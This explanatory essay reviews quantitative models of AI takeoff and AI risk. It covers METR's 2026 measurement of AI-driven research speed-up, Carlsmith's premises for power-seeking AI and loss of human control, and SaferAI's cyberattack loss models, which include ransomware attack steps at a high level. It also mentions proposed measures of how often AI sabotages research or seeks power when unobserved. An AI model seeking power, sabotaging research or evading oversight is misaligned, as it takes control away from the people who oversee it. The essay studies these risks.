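The threshold follows from the assumption that each doubling needs a fixed multiple of the work the previous one needed, so in one sense the modellers built it in. The same is true of the epidemic threshold that Kermack and McKendrick derived from two rates and a multiplication. People can still learn from working out what their assumptions imply.

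Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued about the speed of takeoff years before anybody built these models, Yudkowsky for a fast one and Christiano for a slow one. The arithmetic in the models gives counterexamples to two common arguments. In the models, AI can improve itself without setting off an explosion, and an explosion can happen even if ideas get harder to find. Like Schelling's coins, these examples show only that a conclusion doesn't follow, not what will happen at a real company.

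Research also speeds up at a similar rate just below and just above the threshold, at least for the first few years. With a first doubling of one year, research becomes 32 times faster in 4.5 years if $b$ is 0.95, and in 5.5 years if it is 1.05. In the model, research speed reaches infinity in a finite time only in the first case, but people living through those years would notice little difference. Growth in a company's supply of chips can make the threshold matter even less. Suppose $b$ is 1.2, but growing computing power makes research 20 per cent faster each year. The two effects roughly cancel, and the doublings keep coming about once a year. The AI Futures Model includes growth in computing power, so some of its takeoffs are fast even though $b$ is above 1.

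In the model, an early arrival of superhuman coders also tends to go with a fast takeoff, which looks more surprising. Of the runs where they arrive in 2027, 35 per cent have a $b$ lower than in the *AI 2027* model, about twice the share among all runs. But part of this correlation comes directly from an input assumption that settings which make coding ability improve quickly tend to go with settings which make research taste improve quickly. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the correlation was real, because if AI takes longer to arrive, companies will have built up more computing power by then, and the takeoff could be extremely fast. The test for revealing dynamics is whether a behaviour survives changes to incidental details. The threshold does fairly well on that test, but this correlation hasn't passed it yet.

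### Measuring the speed-up at AI companies

The models made it especially important to know how much AI speeds up AI research. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he would rather extrapolate the speed-up of coding than time horizons, "if only we had the data". He wanted a good study of the speed-up every six months.

Much better data arrived within a year. From August to October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined internal results for released and unreleased models, records of training computation and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks,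 and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, because it might help competitors.

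In September, Anthropic had published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. Anthropic listed about 15,000 research tasks from its July records. Its model Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated it. AI led about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

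The share of research work that AI does differs from how much it speeds research up. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. But AI also collaborated on most of the remaining work, so the true speed-up could be much larger. It could also be smaller if people spend a lot of time checking the results.

Counting lines of code has a similar problem, as METR (2026) showed in July with a small economic model. Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code as before. If code is of little use without other research work, people who can code faster will spend much of the time they save on that other work, so coding must have become at least 23 times faster to explain the eightfold rise. If extra code is valuable by itself, a much smaller speed-up would explain it. The model made no forecast,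 but it was useful for showing that the rise in output alone is not enough to work out how much faster coding became.

A real speed-up doesn't have to come from the feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a 90 per cent acceleration in April 2024, at roughly the same time as reasoning models emerged and the use of reinforcement learning grew. A new training method can therefore nearly double the rate of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that computing power for experiments, rather than training, was a likely driver of faster progress at Anthropic. This matters for takeoff because a company can't keep buying more chips as fast as AI improves its own software.

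The results may also apply less well to messy work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, horizons on real work would be about 20 months behind those on benchmarks, and further behind if the gap continues to grow.

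### When the data surprised the model

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project brought forward its median dates for AI that matches top experts at almost every mental task by about a year and a half, mostly because time horizons were growing faster than it had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added the speed-up of coding and AI companies' revenue as alternatives to time horizons for estimating when coding would be automated, but the dates barely changed.

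METR's assessment had a much larger effect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attributed 80 per cent of METR's doubling to AI and estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast (on a multiplicative scale, $2^{0.8}$ is about 1.74). Less than three months earlier, under the most aggressive version of the group's model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent. Kokotajlo had then put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. Now everyone in the group thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

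To update the model, the group kept only the simulated histories in which AI sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The ATLAS physicists similarly discarded combinations of particle masses that conflicted with existing measurements. In the histories the group kept, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median date moved later, because the added requirement implied slower growth.

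Filtering a model's runs is sensible if one trusts the model's form. But if fewer than 4 per cent of the runs allowed for what happened, the form may be wrong, and the runs that pass the filter will have the same fault. The group recognised this and tried to find out why its model had failed, but reached no firm conclusion. It also tried several simpler methods. For example, extending the growth in Anthropic's September figures gave late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. The results agree fairly well, but the methods all depend on recent growth continuing, and several use data from the same company.

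The group also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all office work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Tadepalli objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Many people who expect a slow takeoff think the hard part comes afterwards, when AI has to master fields where data are difficult to collect, so METR's result gives them no reason to change their minds. The AI Futures Model treats that step as one more stage of the same process, and its authors had already described this part as very rough. So the new data support a faster start to the takeoff much better than they support its later stages.

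The data also don't show which side of the threshold we are on, because a single speed-up, however large, doesn't show how long the next doubling will take. Going from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November is about half a doubling, and estimating $b$ takes at least two full doublings. Even then, the figures would come from a period when people still did much of the research, whereas $b$ describes what happens after they stop. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year *if* the acceleration compounds, and nobody has yet measured whether it will.

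### Did the models prompt the measurements?

Research speed-up was the quantity to watch in the takeoff models, and within a year organisations were measuring it. But they gave reasons other than the models for doing so.

METR was working on the subject before the AI Futures Model appeared. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes research on AI automation as part of an effort to anticipate abilities that could lead to loss of control and to inform how companies and governments manage risk. The more immediate origin of the assessment of Anthropic was probably METR's May 2026 review of a risk report from the company (METR, 2026). METR found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, and criticized the report for overlooking how much AI might speed up research before automating it completely. The new assessment covered both gaps, and the team reviewed Anthropic's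 next risk report as part of the same project. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

That threshold gave people another reason to measure progress. Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. A company with such a rule needs to know its rate of progress whether or not anyone has modelled a takeoff.

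Anthropic said it published its September figures to give the public and governments a better view of AI development while the world considers slowing it down. It rated tasks on a scale of automation borrowed from Epoch AI, which also made GATE, but the scale is not a result of that model.

The best evidence that takeoff models have influenced measurement is *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026), which proposes 14 measurements. It cites work co-written by Davidson on the feedback loop as one reason that automation might speed up progress. Most of the proposed measurements, however, concern oversight, such as how often AI tries to sabotage research and how much time people spend checking its work. Companies and governments trying to stay in control need these measurements, but they aren't necessary for a takeoff model.

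People at METR certainly knew the AI Futures Model, since one of them wrote the simpler rival. Cotra, whose biological anchors Davidson built on, now works there. These connections make it likely that the models had some influence on METR, but they don't show that METR would have measured anything different without them. A shared worry about AI that improves itself would explain both the models and the measurements. Influence in the other direction is much clearer, because the AI Futures Project rebuilt its forecasts around METR's numbers within a week.

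These models would pass a stronger test if someone measured a quantity that the models single out and others would probably overlook. In the AI Futures Model, that quantity is research taste, and especially how quickly it improves as AI becomes more capable, because this largely determines $b$. Lifland told AXRP that research taste had hardly been studied in public and asked others to work on it. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment from 2025, before the model came out, in which AI sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks. Repeating that experiment on each new generation of AI would show how fast this part of research taste is improving, and could show that the model's median $b$ of 1.2 is too high or too low.

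## What are models of AI risk used for?

A takeoff model can estimate how fast AI will improve, but not how much harm the improved AI will do. *Risk models* address that second question by breaking a possible harm into steps and estimating the chance or size of each. The best-known example ends in a single percentage, although it was intended mainly to organise a debate.

### Six premises and a product

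*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) examines one way that AI could cause a catastrophe by 2070, in which people build AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended and then lose control of them. Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, considered systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over humans, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. He divided the argument into premises and gave each one a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

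| Premise | Probability | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
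| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

or about 5 per cent. Carlsmith would have added a point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10 per cent.

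The total is the product of the six probabilities, so the same proportional change in any of them has the same effect on the total. For example, halving any one halves the total. The last column varies only because a premise at 40 per cent can rise further than one at 95 per cent.

This makes the model good at locating a disagreement. Imagine a reader who would put the six premises at 90, 90, 70, 80, 60 and 95 per cent. Her total is 26 per cent, about five times Carlsmith's. Logarithms turn the ratio between the two totals into a sum with one term for each premise:

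$$\ln\frac{0.259}{0.051} \approx \ln\frac{0.90}{0.65} + \ln\frac{0.90}{0.80} + \ln\frac{0.70}{0.40} + \ln\frac{0.80}{0.65} + \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} + \ln\frac{0.95}{0.95}$$

The third term makes up about 35 per cent of the sum, the fifth 25 per cent and the first 20 per cent. If she and Carlsmith had an hour to talk, they should start with how hard it is to build safe systems.

The model is much worse at estimating the overall probability, because errors in the same direction multiply. Raising each of the first five probabilities by a fifth brings the overall figure to 12.8 per cent. Carlsmith's low and high guesses gave overall figures from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent, partly with his mood.

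Splitting a claim into steps can also lower the final probability. Someone who avoids giving any step more than 90 per cent will get at most 53 per cent from six steps and 12 per cent from twenty. People may also give a fifth premise too low a probability because it is hard to imagine what they would believe after seeing four alarming premises come true. Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. But he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent between versions, and he doubted that restating the argument did much to remove such biases.

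He wrote that he mainly hoped to lay out the arguments so that people could debate them productively. The report serves that purpose well. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, matches its claims to his premises, so readers can look up the evidence for whichever step they doubt. His own revision is less useful for debate because the note announcing it gives a new total but no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which step he had come to think more likely.

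Other people have tried to calculate a better total. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a prize competition, Bates argued that averages mislead when the probabilities in a chain are uncertain by several factors of ten. Bates's best estimate of the risk was 1.6 per cent, with a better than even chance that it is below 3 per cent. But a risk that is probably low can still have a high average. If there is a three in four chance that the risk is 1 per cent and a one in four chance that it is 37 per cent, the average is 10 per cent, and anyone insuring against the catastrophe should charge for that. The spread matters more to someone planning research, because it shows how much there is to gain from finding out which figure is right.

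### Mapping the whole argument

Carlsmith's chain has one route to catastrophe, and he pointed out that a catastrophe could still happen if one of his premises were false. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) had already used *fault trees*, which engineers draw to trace a failure back to combinations of causes. If a failure requires several events, the modeller multiplies their probabilities, as Carlsmith did. When any one event is enough, the modeller subtracts the probability that none happens from 1, so two independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each give $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75 per cent. The 2016 model also includes actions that could block a route.

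The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project tried to map the entire debate. Its 2022 report built on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map covers the analogies people reason from, the routes to human-level AI, how suddenly AI might improve, whether training can produce systems with goals of their own, what safety research could change, and how people might lose control of AI. It was meant to reveal *cruxes*, the disagreements on which other disagreements depend. For instance, two people may disagree about whether society would get a warning before a disaster because they disagree about how suddenly AI will improve.

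The project produced the map and a first version of software that could take probabilities, but the report didn't estimate the overall risk. Without an estimate, the map can show who disagrees about what, but not which crux matters most, because its arrows don't show how strongly one question affects another. Filling in the numbers would bring back Carlsmith's difficulty, with many more guesses to combine.

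*Why They Disagree* (2025) works on a smaller scale, breaking particular people's statements into numbered premises. It traces the disagreement between the investor Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky to whether arguments for existential risk make testable claims and whether those arguments contradict themselves. If that is right, a better forecast of AI progress wouldn't bring the two men much closer to agreement.

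### From attack steps to yearly losses

People who model specific harms have more to work with, because some of the harms already happen. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Malcolm Murray and several of the others work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risk. Each model has the same form:

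$$\text{yearly loss} = \text{groups} \times \text{attempts per group} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

Businesses already manage ordinary cyber risk in a similar way. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion paper, describes a leading method that uses Monte Carlo simulation to express the risk as an expected loss in dollars per year.

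One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Criminals break in through a flaw in a website or other exposed system, steal files, lock the originals and demand payment. The team began with how common this would be if AI gave the criminals no help:

- **Groups.** The team assumed that about 700 individuals and gangs carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others, and that about 200 of these are skilled groups of around ten people. It took 40 per cent of the groups to attack businesses of this size, 40 per cent of those to both steal and lock files, and 29 per cent of those to break in this way. That leaves about 9, which the team rounded to 10.
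- **Attempts.** The working time available to a group suggested 150 attempts a year. Known numbers of victims suggested 350, and the steady income needed to keep a group together suggested 400. The team settled on 200.
- **Chance of success.** The team used a standard list of attack tactics and estimated the chance of each step, assuming that the previous one had worked. Its most likely values include 60 per cent for breaking in, 50 per cent for running malicious code and 65 per cent for spreading to other machines.

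Multiplying the most likely values for all the steps, up to and including locking the files, gives a success rate of about 6 per cent. Elsewhere in the same model, the team uses about 10 per cent. With 10 groups making 200 attempts each, the lower rate gives about 130 successful attacks a year and the higher rate gives 200. The other inputs are much less certain. The number of groups ranges from 1 to 40, and the number of attempts from 75 to 500.

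To add AI to the models, the team asked how each number would change if criminals had a system that could solve a particular hacking problem from one of two published tests. Nine security experts answered for the ransomware model, discussed their answers and then answered again. For the other eight models, the team had Claude answer as five imaginary experts. On the ransomware model, where both gave estimates, Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimates gave a much larger increase in total risk than Claude's, more than ten times larger in some comparisons.

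With the best AI of autumn 2025, seven of the nine models showed more risk than without AI. The other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, showed less. Claude had suggested that AI tools might get in the attackers' way, but Murray and colleagues found that part of the fall came from how Claude expressed uncertainty. It often gave a narrower and more symmetrical range than the one for attacks without AI. For quantities, the models use a distribution with the average

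$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible values and $m$ is the most likely one. If there are between 1 and 40 groups and most likely 10, the average is 13.5. Narrowing the range to between 5 and 15 lowers the average to 10. About a quarter of the attackers disappear, although nobody has changed the most likely number. So the apparent fall in risk fails the test for revealing a dynamic, because it depends on an incidental feature of the method.

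The models are more useful for deciding what to measure. AI increased the risk most in the model of amateur phishing, which is plausible because AI writes convincing personal emails. But both published tests measure hacking skill, and the team found no suitable test of how well AI deceives people. The largest estimated increase therefore rests on some of the least relevant evidence, which is a good reason to build such a test. The models are less useful for choosing among the four main quantities, because all four contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

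The team hopes the models will help defenders choose protections, testers design better tests, developers decide whether to release a system, and governments set limits on risk. It also says the results are not a forecast and that nobody should base decisions on the exact numbers yet. The first two uses are compatible with this warning because they need only a rough ranking, but setting a limit on expected losses requires a roughly correct estimate of the amount.

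### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that governments shouldn't act on estimates of existential risk. They considered three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count similar past cases, but no past case resembles human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can use well-tested physics to extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody has such a theory of technology and government. That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which they called "feelings dressed up as numbers".

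titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, makes a similar point about data. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but the count covers only present AI, and people are worried about future systems.

Forecasters' judgements also differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and forecasting experts spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the forecasting experts' was 0.38 per cent.

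Narayanan and Kapoor argued that track records can't settle who is right. They imagined one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell which of the two is better.

That number overstates the difficulty because it applies when the forecasters answer different questions, so that chance differences between the questions obscure the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1 per cent, roughly a thousand questions are enough. On the scoring rule that Narayanan and Kapoor used for their figure, the second forecaster does worse by 0.0025 points per question on average, and this difference typically varies by about 0.05 from question to question. But nobody has a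 thousand questions that resemble extinction by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about the lack of similar cases still holds.

They also argued on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's hunch is not such a reason. They did not object to academics and companies making these forecasts, and they welcomed forecasts of more measurable things, such as AI's economic effects. For existential risk, they wanted policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

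The podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (Doom Debates, 2024) missed the point when it accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, since they had written that they didn't object in principle to probabilities for unique events. Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, gave a more practical defence in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that such probabilities can be useful for policy and that publishing forecasts shows who predicts AI progress well.

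Aryeh Englander, who had worked on the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, which is also a confident claim about something they said nobody could estimate. Englander added that if policies should help when the risk is negligible, they should also help when it is high. This is a fair objection. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof, which is a view about politics rather than evidence.

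Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know what difference a policy would make, which an estimate of the total risk doesn't show. If people were certain to deflect any incoming asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but they would still have to deflect it. A forecaster's estimate of 5 per cent for AI risk likewise includes guesses about the precautions people will take. Splitting the risk into steps helps because one can then ask which step a policy would change and by how much.

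*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available. But it points out that officials can ask experts for things other than probabilities, and it recommends other tools for handling uncertainty. For example, an official could look for policies that do reasonably well across many possible futures, as Lempert, Popper and Bankes did.

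Narayanan and Kapoor have since developed their own alternative. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They want *resilience*, society's ability to withstand harm, to become central to managing the risks. None of the four theses that sum up their view includes a probability of catastrophe. Resilience is the kind of policy the 2024 essay recommended, since measures such as better defences against cyberattacks are useful whether the risk of extinction is 0.4 per cent or 10 per cent.

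They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and plan to test for it regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

### What developers and regulators use

Developers' safety frameworks mostly use simpler rules. Murray and colleagues describe the usual practice as if-then commitments, in which a company adds protections once tests show that a system has a dangerous ability. They object that the company never measures the risk itself, so it can't say how much the protections reduce the risk or whether they are enough.

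Informal risk models help set these thresholds. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, starts from the ways a system could cause severe harm and works out the minimum capability it would need to play a part in one of them. This doesn't require estimating how likely each path is. A threshold is too high if someone could cause the harm with a system below it, perhaps by combining that system with other tools.

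The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to modelling the most serious risks and estimating how likely and how severe they are. The estimates can be in words, and companies must define their levels of risk by what a system can do, with numerical risk estimates optional. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), another of SaferAI's companion papers, is meant to work for all four categories of risk the code covers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For loss of control, modellers have no past cases to start from that are comparable to the ransomware gangs' victims.

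If a regulator set a limit on expected losses, the choice of experts could determine whether a system passed. In the ransomware model, replacing the human experts with Claude could change the estimated increase in risk by more than a factor of ten. A threshold based on test scores avoids this problem but does not show how much harm it prevents.

Defenders can choose between safeguards without knowing the total loss. Halving any one of the number of groups, the number of attempts, the chance of success or the damage would halve the loss, so the best safeguard is the one that achieves the largest proportional cut for its cost. Murray and colleagues suggest that defenders prioritize the steps where AI helps attackers most, but those may not be the cheapest steps to defend. Their models can't yet compare AI's help at each step with the cost of defending it, because they leave out how defenders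 would respond. The models also assume that attackers can get around any safeguards the AI's developer has built in.

Research priorities depend on which estimates new evidence could change. In Carlsmith's chain, making either of the two 40 per cent premises certain would have the same effect on the overall probability. But researchers can already test the premise about how hard safe systems are to build, by training systems and checking whether they seek power when they seem to be unobserved. An experiment on whether trillion-dollar damage would grow into a permanent loss of human control is much harder to design.
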